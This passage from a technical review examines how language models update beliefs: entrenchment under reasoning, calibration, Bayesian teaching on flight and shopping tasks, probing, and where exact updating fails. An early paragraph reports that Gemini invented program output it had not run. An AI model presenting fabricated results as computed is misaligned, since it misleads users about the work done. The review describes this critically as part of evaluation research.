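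| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Telling Gemini not to simulate stopped it from inventing output, but it then made a different error. It replaced distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. Once it could run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million random values for each protein, and its divergence over all the runs fell close to zero. Not all reasoning models invent output in this situation, since Gemma 4 31B went straight to a rough approximation. But a developer should check that a program ran before trusting the numbers in a well-written derivation.

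The small differences between the oracle's posterior and the one Gemini calculated with code may not all be Gemini's errors. The oracle averages over the hidden attributes separately for each experiment and then multiplies the results. Gemini's program multiplied first and then averaged, which is correct if the protein keeps the same attributes from one experiment to the next. The same problem arises when four bookings follow one employer's travel policy.

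Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need external belief-tracking systems such as BED-LLM. That conclusion depends on where the likelihoods come from. ProteinWorld supplies all of its likelihoods, and those in 20 Questions mostly follow from facts about animals that a model can state with near certainty.

### Inference improves more than the choice of evidence

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the current version of *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, mentioned earlier, compared people and models on a task in which they had to choose their own observations. There are four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red 50% of the time. In each of 2 to 15 rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable, and the player presses one of the others and sees red or green.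 The player then names the biased button. The instructions state the percentages, so the likelihoods are known. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

A player using the best possible strategy would name the right button in 67.8% of games. To find out why players fall short, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The gap between 67.8% and that figure is the loss from poor choices of button while collecting evidence, and the rest of the player's shortfall is the loss from poor inference.

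The 46 people who each completed 100 games succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. They lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through inference. Models with extended reasoning instead lost more through their choices (5.1 points on average) than through inference (2.9). Across the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the loss from choices by only 3.0.

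At the end, the reasoning models usually named the button most likely to be biased, but along the way they pressed it less consistently than people did. Too little thinking does not explain this difference, because the open model gpt-oss-20b used more tokens when choosing buttons than when naming the biased one. The best strategy is also simple, since it only involves pressing the available button most likely to be biased each time. An assistant could similarly draw sound conclusions from a traveller's answers and still ask the wrong questions.

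### Reasoning that strengthens a first opinion

Reasoning can also strengthen an opinion without any new evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, tested for this with the martingale property, under which a model's current probability should not predict the direction of its next change. They fitted the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

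where $b$ is the probability before or after some reasoning. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The scores apply to single reasoning steps, so they can build up. At a score of 0.1, the gap between two probabilities grows by 10% per step, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would drift to about 0.66 and 0.34 after five steps.

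The experiment covered forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Each model reasoned step by step in one setting and debated a copy of itself in another. He et al. ran every combination with no system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged self-criticism, and with a prompt containing instructions to argue only for the model's existing view.

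With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had positive scores. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Prompts encouraging self-criticism hardly changed the overall average (0.072, compared with 0.075 without them). Debate reduced entrenchment overall.

Random error in the measured probabilities can't explain the positive scores. If the first measurement is too high by chance, the next is likely to be lower, which pushes the slope down. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using the probability from the previous step. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o supplied the probabilities by reading the reasoning. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive it found the text. Its ratings agreed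 fairly well with those of two people, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on small samples.

Useful reasoning can also produce a positive score. Suppose a model starts too cautiously, giving 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. Reasoning that moves these to 0.8 and 0.2 corrects both, but the score is 2. He et al. answer this objection with forecasting results, in which higher scores went with worse Brier scores. Combinations with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a score of about 0.04 did worse. They could not show the same link for paper decisions, and the ChangeMyView questions have no recorded answers. The best evidence of harm therefore comes from forecasting, where entrenchment was weakest.

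The three negative scores raise another doubt because they all came from paper decisions with the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing view. That prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

Most of these models had no special training to reason at length, but DeepSeek R1 did, and it was the least entrenched. With no system prompt, its scores were 0.021, 0.050 and 0.068 for forecasting, ChangeMyView and paper decisions, compared with 0.034, 0.116 and 0.103 for DeepSeek V3. When the evidence changed in an example game from Guiomar and colleagues' button task, gpt-oss-20b kept its early favourite at low reasoning effort but switched at high effort. Trained reasoning may therefore entrench opinions less than a prompt to think step by step, though He and colleagues did not study this systematically.

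### When the model has to supply the numbers

Better training does not remove the problem of unknown inputs. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics at different levels of reasoning effort. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely conscientious, and the answer is close to a prior about what people are like. The models also gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

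Neither accuracy nor calibration improved consistently with reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% to 37%. Across all models and effort levels, including two models without reasoning, the models' ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Widening the ranges by an amount learned from questions with known answers corrected most of the overconfidence, but an assistant that never learns users' actual goals can't make that correction.

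More reasoning can raise confidence in wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, going from low to high effort increased calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models judged correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a system that could search for evidence.

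Reasoning models did better in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), where their stated confidence tracked their accuracy more closely than that of other models. They also rounded less, giving multiples of 5% in 61.1% of their answers, against 91.4% for models without reasoning. Reasoning thus seems to help a model use the information it has, but it can't supply a missing fact about the world or a particular person.

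Inferring a goal from ordinary conversation is usually the harder case, because the model has to estimate the likelihoods itself. Suppose a traveller says, "The early one's fine, I suppose, if it isn't too dear." Nobody has measured how often people with each goal say this. If a model starts from even odds and estimates likelihoods of 0.7 for "save money" and 0.2 for "save time", correct arithmetic gives "save money" a probability of 0.78. If the true likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.4, the answer should be 0.56. A model that already favours "save money" might also choose likelihoods that support it, and the calculation would then make its initial opinion look like a conclusion drawn from evidence. Samanta and colleagues could calculate a correct posterior for coin flips and film ratings, but they had none for their simulated conversations.

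If a developer specifies how travellers with each goal choose between flights, for example with a softmax choice model, a reasoning model or a program can calculate what four bookings imply about a traveller's goal. The result is as good as the choice model. For remarks in conversation, a developer could ask the language model for the likelihood of each remark under each goal in a separate call, before the model says which goal it thinks is most likely, and use code to do the multiplication. This would keep an early guess from influencing the likelihoods, but someone would still have to compare them with what real travellers say.

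## Training models to update as a Bayesian would

When a developer can specify how people with each goal choose, a program can do the updating. For many kinds of product, people want too many different things for anyone to write such a specification. Developers can instead train the language model itself to learn more from people's choices. Researchers have trained some models to copy an exact Bayesian reasoner and others to agree with their own later answers.

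### Learning from an exact reasoner's guesses

*Bayesian teaching* means fine-tuning a language model to imitate the guesses of an exact Bayesian reasoner. Qiu and colleagues tried it on their flight task, where small models without fine-tuning had learned little or nothing over five rounds. Their exact reasoner, the Bayesian Assistant, recommended flights to each of the 624 simulated travellers and updated its probabilities after every choice the traveller made. The researchers then fine-tuned the language models on the text of these dialogues. There were ten dialogues per traveller, for a total of 6,240 dialogues and 31,200 recommendations.

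Training raises the probability that the model gives to the Assistant's recommendations. The traveller's replies serve only as evidence, and the model isn't trained to predict them. The dialogues contain no probabilities or description of what the traveller wants, so the model must learn from examples alone why the Assistant offers one traveller the early flight and another the cheap one.

About 40% of the Assistant's recommendations over a whole dialogue are wrong, and the model learns to copy those too. Before the traveller's first choice, the average weight on every feature is zero, so all three flights tie and the Assistant's guess is arbitrary. Its accuracy rises to 58% after one choice and 81% after five.

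*Oracle teaching* means fine-tuning on the correct answers instead. The dialogues have the same format, but the assistant always recommends the flight the traveller is about to choose, even in the first round.

Qiu and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models in both ways, which took about an hour per model on four graphics processors. For Bayesian teaching, they also tried training on pairs of better and worse recommendations, which worked about as well. Updating only a small set of added parameters worked slightly less well.

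### Why a guess can teach more than the right answer

In theory, oracle teaching should work at least as well. As *Everything Is Prediction* explains, training a model to predict the next token under the logarithmic score teaches it the probability of each continuation. Suppose a traveller's choices so far leave a 50% chance that they will pick flight A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Over many similar dialogues, the oracle recommends the flights at these rates. A model with enough data would learn these probabilities and could then recommend A.

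The correct answers may even be a better training target than the Assistant's recommendations, because the Assistant doesn't always recommend the flight the traveller is most likely to choose. It averages the weights the traveller might have, according to their probability, and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to care only about a low price or only about a short flight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flight has price 0 and duration 1, the second has price 1 and duration 0, and the third has 0.4 for both. The traveller would choose the first flight if they cared about price and the second if they cared about duration, but the Assistant would recommend the third. Its 81% accuracy is therefore not a strict upper limit, although Qiu and colleagues treat it as one.

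In practice, the Assistant's guesses are less noisy than the oracle's recommendations. Apart from ties, the guesses depend only on information that is also available to the model, so similar dialogues lead to similar recommendations. The oracle's recommendations depend on preferences hidden from the model, so two nearly identical dialogues can end in different recommendations. Estimating a probability of 0.5 from single outcomes with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 examples of the same situation, but few situations in the training data repeat.

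Qiu and colleagues tested a different explanation, that wrong recommendations help because they stop the model from memorising its training data. They replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong flights. Gemma 2 trained on these dialogues barely outperformed the untrained version, so wrong answers don't help by themselves.

This result also fits the noise explanation. In the example above, the random errors would change how often the oracle recommends each flight from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 32% and 28%. Flight A is still the most common answer, but its lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the model needs more data to detect it.

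More direct evidence that noise matters comes from Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a language model invent nearly 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics and write a probabilistic program for each. Running the program gives an exact or approximate posterior for questions such as how strong a player is. They then fine-tuned small models to match the whole posterior $p_k$ over the numbers from 0 to 100, by minimizing

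$$-\sum_k p_k \log \hat p_k$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the model's token probability for the number $k$. This gave more accurate models than training on single outcomes drawn from the same programs, although single outcomes are cheap enough to produce hundreds of times as many examples. It also worked better than training on the posterior's average alone.

Training can help even when the teacher's prior is wrong. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on three versions of the Assistant, which had a uniform prior, Gemma's own prior and the opposite of Gemma's prior. The uniform prior, which matched the simulated travellers, worked best and the opposite prior worst, but all three gave far better results than no training.

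These experiments do not show whether the teacher has to follow Bayes' rule or only be consistent. A program that always recommended the flight most similar to the traveller's earlier choices would also be consistent. Comparing it with the Bayesian Assistant as a teacher would show which is needed, but Qiu and colleagues did not do this.

### Results on flights, hotels and shopping

After Bayesian teaching, the models agreed with the Assistant's recommendations about 80% of the time, more often than after oracle teaching. Their accuracy also rose from round to round, whereas the untrained versions hardly improved. The table gives Gemma 2's accuracy after the last round, calculated from the estimates in Qiu and colleagues' statistical analysis.

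| Task | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37.0% | 61.0% | 75.5% | 14.5 points |
| Hotels | 36.7% | 53.4% | 66.1% | 12.7 points |
| Web shopping | 54.0% | 61.1% | 72.6% | 11.5 points |

The models had trained only on flights. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task but describes the options by distance to the city centre, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task uses titles and descriptions of real products, and its simulated customers want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody has written an exact Bayesian reasoner for the shopping task, so Qiu and colleagues compared the models with versions trained directly on shopping dialogues, which did better still.

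The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was less consistent in web shopping than the table suggests. Qwen 2.5 improved by about 23 points with oracle teaching, and Bayesian teaching was not significantly better. Llama 3.1 improved significantly with Bayesian teaching but not with oracle teaching. The shopping results are therefore good evidence that training on flights helps, but weaker evidence that the teacher has to be Bayesian.

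Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding some that never appeared in training, such as the number of checked bags. Eight features give 390,624 possible travellers instead of 624. The task became harder for the Bayesian Assistant too, and the trained models fell only moderately further behind it. This suggests the models had not merely memorised the 624 travellers, who appeared in both training and testing.

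The trained models also learned more from more informative choices, unlike the untrained Gemma 2. Bayesian teaching produced the stronger effect, but the amount the trained model learned levelled off when a choice was very informative by the Assistant's calculations.

### Stated preferences after training

Before training, fewer than half of the models' recommendations matched those that a program computed from their stated preferences. Both kinds of training raised this agreement, and Bayesian teaching raised it more.

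Some of the rise would happen even if the two methods had nothing in common, because two accurate methods often give the same answer. If each picks the right flight 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in

$$0.75^2 + \frac{0.25^2}{2} \approx 0.59$$

of cases. The second term covers cases in which both pick the same wrong flight. With the untrained Gemma 2's accuracies of 37% and 48%, the same calculation gives only 34%. Higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model now acts on the preferences it states.

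Better evidence is that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also became more accurate at stating travellers' preferences, although the training dialogues never mentioned those preferences. Qwen 2.5's recommendations improved, but a program using the preferences it stated did no better than before training. Asking the trained Qwen what a traveller wanted would therefore miss most of what it had learned, and an assistant built on it could recommend the right flight while describing the traveller's preferences to them incorrectly.

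Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 to state the preferences to which the Assistant assigned the highest probability, without training it to recommend flights. Its recommendations improved, but less than when it was trained on recommendations. Training on both gave the best results and brought Gemma close to the Assistant's accuracy.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation between beliefs and decisions. They measure a decision's *regret*, its expected cost above that of the best decision, and split it into two parts:

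$$\underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{from the stated probability}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^{\hat p}, p^*)}_{\text{from acting differently}}$$

Here $L(a, p)$ is the expected loss from action $a$ when the probability is $p$. The correct probability is $p^*$, and the best action given it is $a^*$. The model states the probability $\hat p$, for which the best action would be $a^{\hat p}$, but takes the action $\hat a$.

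Suppose an assistant must decide whether to book a cheap flight without asking. The loss is 7 if it books the flight for a traveller who wants to save time, and 3 if it doesn't book it for one who wants to save money. If the correct probability of "save money" is 0.75, the expected loss is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 for booking and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for not booking, so the assistant should book. If the assistant outputs a probability of 0.60, acting on that figure would mean not booking, which would add 0.50 to the expected loss. If it books anyway, the second part of the regret is −0.50 and the total is zero, so checking only its decisions would not reveal the wrong probability.

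Sun and colleagues rewarded small models for accurate probabilities, for good decisions or for both. The tasks used tables of past cases, weather descriptions and clinical notes, all with known correct probabilities. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved them, but decisions made in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly improved the stated probabilities. Training on a mix of both kinds of examples improved both probabilities and decisions, whether the model stated its probability in the same conversation as its decision or in a separate one. Training an assistant to make better recommendations may therefore not give a developer accurate probabilities over goals.

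### What changes inside the trained model

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2. It set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker. The model should make the same choices as the Bayesian Assistant, represent the same beliefs (probabilities over the traveller's preferences), use those beliefs to choose, and turn them into choices the same way the Assistant does.

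Gemma recommended the same flight as the Assistant in 84% of cases after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The oracle-taught model's disagreements were less sensible, with averages of 48% and 26%. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change how often either model agreed with the Assistant. This is encouraging given how much order affects other models, but a model could change its recommendation in many dialogues and still agree with the Assistant equally often. Agreement also doesn't show how a model reaches its choices, since different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation.

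The Bayesian-taught model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74 and the oracle-taught model 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the Assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the trained models may be less sensitive to uncertainty. But the 0.46 comes from applying a softmax with $\beta = 1$ to the flights' expected scores, and is not the probability that the traveller will choose that flight. The Assistant's picks are right 81% of the time.

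It is fairer to compare each model's average confidence with its own accuracy. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 75.5% after Bayesian teaching, so an average confidence of 0.74 is about right. After oracle teaching, accuracy was 61%, so an average confidence of 0.72 is too high. However, better imitation could make the Bayesian-taught model overconfident, because a perfect imitator would give almost 100% probability to the Assistant's recommendation, which is wrong 19% of the time. Developers who need calibrated token probabilities would do better to train on whole distributions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

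After training, linear probes could partly recover the Assistant's beliefs from the model's activations. For the prior before the last round, the best probe had a KL divergence from the Assistant's beliefs of 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching, compared with more than 0.6 for a uniform guess. For the posterior after the last round, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Probes on the untrained model recovered almost nothing, so the training must have added this information. The probes can't show that the model uses it, and dialogues in which the beliefs were decoded more accurately did not have better choice probabilities.

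The paper also tests whether the model represents the likelihood, but it measures the change in belief from one round to the next. The correlation between the decoded and true changes was 0.59 after Bayesian teaching and 0.53 after oracle teaching. A probe that can decode the beliefs in both rounds should also be able to decode the difference between them, so this result is not separate evidence that the model computes a likelihood and multiplies by it.

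To test whether a model's beliefs about the traveller affect its recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues edited those beliefs. They averaged the model's activations over the 500 training dialogues in which the Assistant assigned the highest probability to the traveller wanting, say, low prices. They then blended this average into the model's activations after the fourth round of a new dialogue. The model's recommendation should change only in dialogues where the same change of belief would change the Assistant's recommendation. The score averages the success rates for dialogues where the recommendation should change and dialogues where it should stay the same, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.5.

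The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of the edit mattered. The oracle-taught model scored 0.52 according to the main text and 0.54 according to the detailed results, both close to no effect. But the researchers chose the strength and location of the edits to suit the Bayesian-taught model, so other settings might have worked better for the oracle-taught one. The effect was smaller in Llama and close to zero in Qwen, so the paper's evidence that Bayesian-taught models use their beliefs is strong only for Gemma.

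The edit had to cover many tokens and several layers to work, which suggests that the model does not store its belief in one place. Another experiment blocked parts of the model's access to earlier text. When the model had access to every earlier choice but could not build on its intermediate results, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68. When it had access to only the latest choice and had to carry earlier evidence forward, agreement fell to 0.56. The model seems to recompute its belief from all the evidence each time rather than update a running posterior. If so, deleting old bookings to shorten a long conversation may remove evidence that the model has not stored elsewhere.

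Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped beliefs between the two versions of Gemma. Edits built from the Bayesian-taught model's activations raised the oracle-taught model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and edits in the other direction lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the model's beliefs and how it turns them into choices, although activations from one model may also work less well in the other because the two encode information differently.

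In another test, a program chose flights by applying the Assistant's rule to the beliefs that the probes decoded. The table shows how often the models and the program each agreed with the Assistant.

| Model | Teaching | Model's own choice | Program using decoded beliefs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Bayesian | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 | Oracle | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | Bayesian | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
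| Llama 3.1 | Oracle | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bayesian | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Oracle | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

For Gemma, the gap between Bayesian and oracle teaching shrinks from 15 points to 8 when the program makes the choice, so roughly half of Bayesian teaching's advantage comes from better beliefs and half from better use of them. For Qwen the gap doesn't shrink, which suggests Bayesian teaching improved its beliefs but not how it uses them.

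The paper's title comes from the small gain for the Bayesian-taught Gemma, whose choices are almost as good as its decoded beliefs allow. The same is true of Llama but not of Qwen, whose choices fall 7 points short of that limit. This comparison assumes that the probes find all the relevant information in the model. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. If they do, the true limit is higher, and the model makes less use of its beliefs than the table suggests.

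The probes also help explain why Qwen answers questions about preferences inaccurately. A program using beliefs decoded from the trained network agreed with the Assistant in 80% of cases, so the network contains useful information about the traveller that asking for a rating from 1 to 5 does not retrieve.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Bayesian teaching needs an exact reasoner for the model to imitate, but a model can also train on its own output. In an early example, Betz and Richardson (2023, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*) trained small language models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated. This self-training gradually made the models' probabilities more coherent.

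*From Drift to Coherence* tries to remove the drift described earlier, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly and its probabilities shift over the first few answers, then settle. The drift was smaller when the prompt included a few "seed" answers that the model had given in separate conversations.

The paper then trains the model to give the settled probabilities from the start. Let $\hat p^{(k)}$ be the model's probabilities for its $k$th next answer, averaged over several simulated series. For an earlier step $k_1$ and a later step $k_2$, the *self-consistency loss* is the cross-entropy

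$$-\sum_a \hat p^{(k_2)}(a)\, \log \hat p^{(k_1)}(a)$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. Training treats the later probabilities as fixed and moves the earlier ones towards them. If a model first gives "save money" 0.6 and settles at 0.8, the loss is 0.59. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the first answer is also 0.8. If only 60% of such travellers want to save money, this training replaces a correct probability with a wrong one.

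The settled probabilities can be worse. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but its long series of answers without seeds gave the right answer 50% of the time. After self-consistency training with five seeds, accuracy was about the same as for direct questions on all three sets tested. Expected calibration error fell from 0.246 to 0.157, from 0.125 to 0.085 and from 0.107 to 0.067. With one seed, calibration improved on one set and got worse on the other two. The paper concludes that coherence does not guarantee calibration.

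Self-consistency training reduces drift when nothing new has happened, which might help an assistant that rereads its own notes. But it can't replace learning from evidence, because it does not teach the model how much to change its probabilities for a traveller's goals when the traveller books a flight. A model that never changed those probabilities would satisfy the martingale property perfectly and learn nothing from the bookings.

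### Whether the training teaches a general skill

van Steenkiste and Linzen describe the skills that Bayesian teaching produces as "not task-specific" and suggest that models can learn the core principles of Bayesian inference. The gains on hotels and shopping support part of this claim, since the models clearly learned something that applies beyond flights.

However, the new tasks are similar to the old one. In all of them, a customer with fixed preferences sees several options over five rounds, and the assistant receives the right answer after each recommendation. In the flight and hotel tasks, the simulated customer also always picks the option with the highest score. A model could do well by learning to find what earlier choices have in common. This is useful, and the untrained models mostly didn't do it, but it falls short of weighing evidence by its likelihood ratio.

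Noisy choices could help distinguish the two, because a Bayesian should then treat one cheap booking as weak evidence and four as strong. Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models with real people and with simulated travellers who sometimes picked a flight that was not their best option. When the simulated travellers did so 10% to 60% of the time, the Bayesian-taught Gemma 2 was more accurate than the oracle-taught one. The benefit of the training therefore extends to noisy choices, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model weighed the evidence by its strength. Qiu and colleagues did not test travellers whose preferences change, for whom recent bookings should count for more. They also did not test remarks instead of choices, which need a different likelihood. The training dialogues had no noise and included the instruction that preferences stay the same, so the model got no practice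 with unreliable or outdated choices.

Zhang and colleagues' results cast more doubt on whether training teaches a general skill of updating. They trained models to give good posteriors across thousands of scenarios, and even models trained only on sports made better predictions on healthcare questions. But when they tested the fully trained Llama 3 on Qiu and colleagues' flight task, which requires inferring a traveller's preferences from choices, its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%.

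Calibration on the flight task improved, with the expected calibration error falling from 0.467 to 0.218 and the logarithmic score from 2.91 to 1.25 (lower is better). But a model that ignored the traveller and gave each of the three flights a probability of one-third would have an even better logarithmic score, 1.10. The trained model had mostly become less confident, which makes it safer than an overconfident assistant but no better at working out what the traveller wants.

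Qiu, Zhang, Sun and their colleagues fine-tuned only small models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or models trained to reason at length. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed these same trained models, and the two papers share authors, so the later work is not an independent replication.

Frontier models may need this training less. Sun and colleagues also tested them without further training, using tables of past cases from which the model had to estimate a probability and make a decision. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort made no consequential errors when the cases had at most one feature. As the number of features grew, errors in the probabilities became the main problem for the models that had done well on the simple cases. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability directly, it reliably chose the right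 action with reasoning switched on, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Filbry and colleagues likewise conclude that current models with suitable tools can already make complex updates.

Bayesian teaching would be most valuable in tasks such as web shopping, where tools help least because nobody can write down the likelihoods. A useful next experiment would be to train a large reasoning model on flights and then test it with shoppers who sometimes choose at random or change their minds. The experiment should include an oracle-taught model for comparison, because the advantage of Bayesian teaching was smallest in shopping.

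## When exact Bayesian updating gives worse answers

When a language model breaks Bayes' rule, a program can apply the rule to the model's own prior and likelihoods, but this doesn't always give the best answers. Chen and colleagues measured the information processing gap for several ways of updating and compared how well each one did on the task. Updates that followed a learned heuristic often did better than exact Bayesian ones.

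This is surprising because no method using the same evidence should beat exact updating on average. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all travellers with the same booking history want to save money. An assistant gets the best expected score by stating the probability $q$, and Bayes' rule gives $q$ if the prior and the likelihoods are right.

If another method does better than exact updating, the prior or the likelihoods must be wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of the world is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the process that produced the evidence. This is consistent with Zellner's argument that Bayes' rule loses no information, because the rule also preserves any errors in the prior and likelihoods. The way the probabilities are read out may also contribute. A model that answers directly can use the tone of a whole conversation, while a rounded likelihood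 for each remark leaves much of that out.

### Four bookings from one decision

Four cheap bookings justify odds of 81:1 that the traveller is a money-saver, a probability of 0.988, only if the traveller decides afresh each time. If the traveller compared flights once and has rebooked the same one ever since, the probability of all four bookings equals the probability of the first, which is 0.75 for a money-saver and 0.25 for a time-saver. The odds should then be 3:1, a probability of 0.75.

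A model with an update exponent of 0.25 gets this right, since $81^{0.25} = 3$. A developer who compared it with a program that multiplies the likelihoods would wrongly conclude that the model under-updates.

The right exponent depends on how much the bookings repeat one another. For $n$ copies of one decision, it is $1/n$. If the traveller instead rebooks the previous flight without thinking half the time and decides afresh otherwise, the probability of another cheap booking after the first is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 for a money-saver and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 for a time-saver. Each repeat then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 instead of 3. Four cheap bookings give odds of $3 \times 1.4^3$, or about 8.2:1, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.48.

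A single exponent is still only a rough correction. If this traveller books the fast flight after three cheap ones, they must have made a new decision, so the fast booking counts at full strength and divides the odds by 3. The result is $3 \times 1.4^2 / 3$, or about 2:1. Applying an exponent of 0.48 to all four bookings gives 2.9:1 instead, because it weakens the evidence from the fast booking as much as the evidence from the repeated cheap ones.

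### One careless choice

Qiu and colleagues gave their Bayesian Assistant an all-or-nothing likelihood. In the two-goal example, this would mean that money-savers always book the cheap flight and time-savers never do. If a traveller who wants to save money accidentally books the fast flight first, the probability of "save money" drops to 0, and no later evidence can raise it. If the next booking is cheap, its likelihood is 0 under the only remaining goal, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0, which is undefined.

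Allowing for occasional mistakes solves this problem. If each kind of traveller books the wrong flight 2% of the time, the mistaken booking takes the odds of "save money" to 1:49. The next cheap booking brings them back to even, and another takes them to 49:1. An update exponent can't solve the problem, because it leaves zero probabilities at zero.

Language models sometimes produce such zeros themselves. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. When Claude had to state the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 95%. The 95% is inconsistent with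 a likelihood of zero, but it is safer because an assistant could still revise it after learning that "performed surgery" meant assisting the surgeon.

### People who contradict their stated preferences

Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on choices made by 500 people acting as travellers. Each person rated their preferences for the four flight features, then made five choices, each among three flights. The researchers told them to follow their stated preferences and made them think for at least 30 seconds before choosing. Even so, only 60% of their choices matched the flight that scored highest under their own ratings, compared with 33% by chance.

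If each choice had an independent 60% chance of matching, only 8% of people would match all five times. An all-or-nothing likelihood would rule out the stated preferences of the other 92%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain every mismatch. Someone who wants low prices but refuses to leave before 6 a.m. has a preference that four weights can't express, so their choices may repeatedly contradict their ratings.

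The untrained models predicted these people's choices well from the start but did not improve over the five rounds. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a model could do well by relying on its prior. The Bayesian-taught models did improve, and they predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant, but they beat the untrained models in only some model families.

The Assistant had two disadvantages with real people. Its likelihood did not allow for inconsistent choices, and its uniform prior gave equal probability to preferring expensive flights and preferring cheap ones. Tests with simulated travellers isolate the first problem, because the uniform prior was correct for them. When these travellers picked something other than their best flight 10% to 60% of the time, the Bayesian-taught Gemma 2 again beat the Assistant, so a wrong likelihood was enough by itself to make exact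 updating do worse.

Qiu and colleagues did not test a symbolic program whose likelihood allows for mistakes, so their conclusion from this result, that language models cope better with noise than symbolic programs do, is too broad. Such a program could give the best flight for a goal a 0.6 probability of being chosen, based on the 60% match rate, and each of the other two flights 0.2. A choice that is best for one goal but not for another would multiply the odds in favor of the first goal by 3, and a later choice that is best only for the second could cancel that change. A trained model would have to beat this program to show an advantage over symbolic methods.

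### Language models expect people to be too rational

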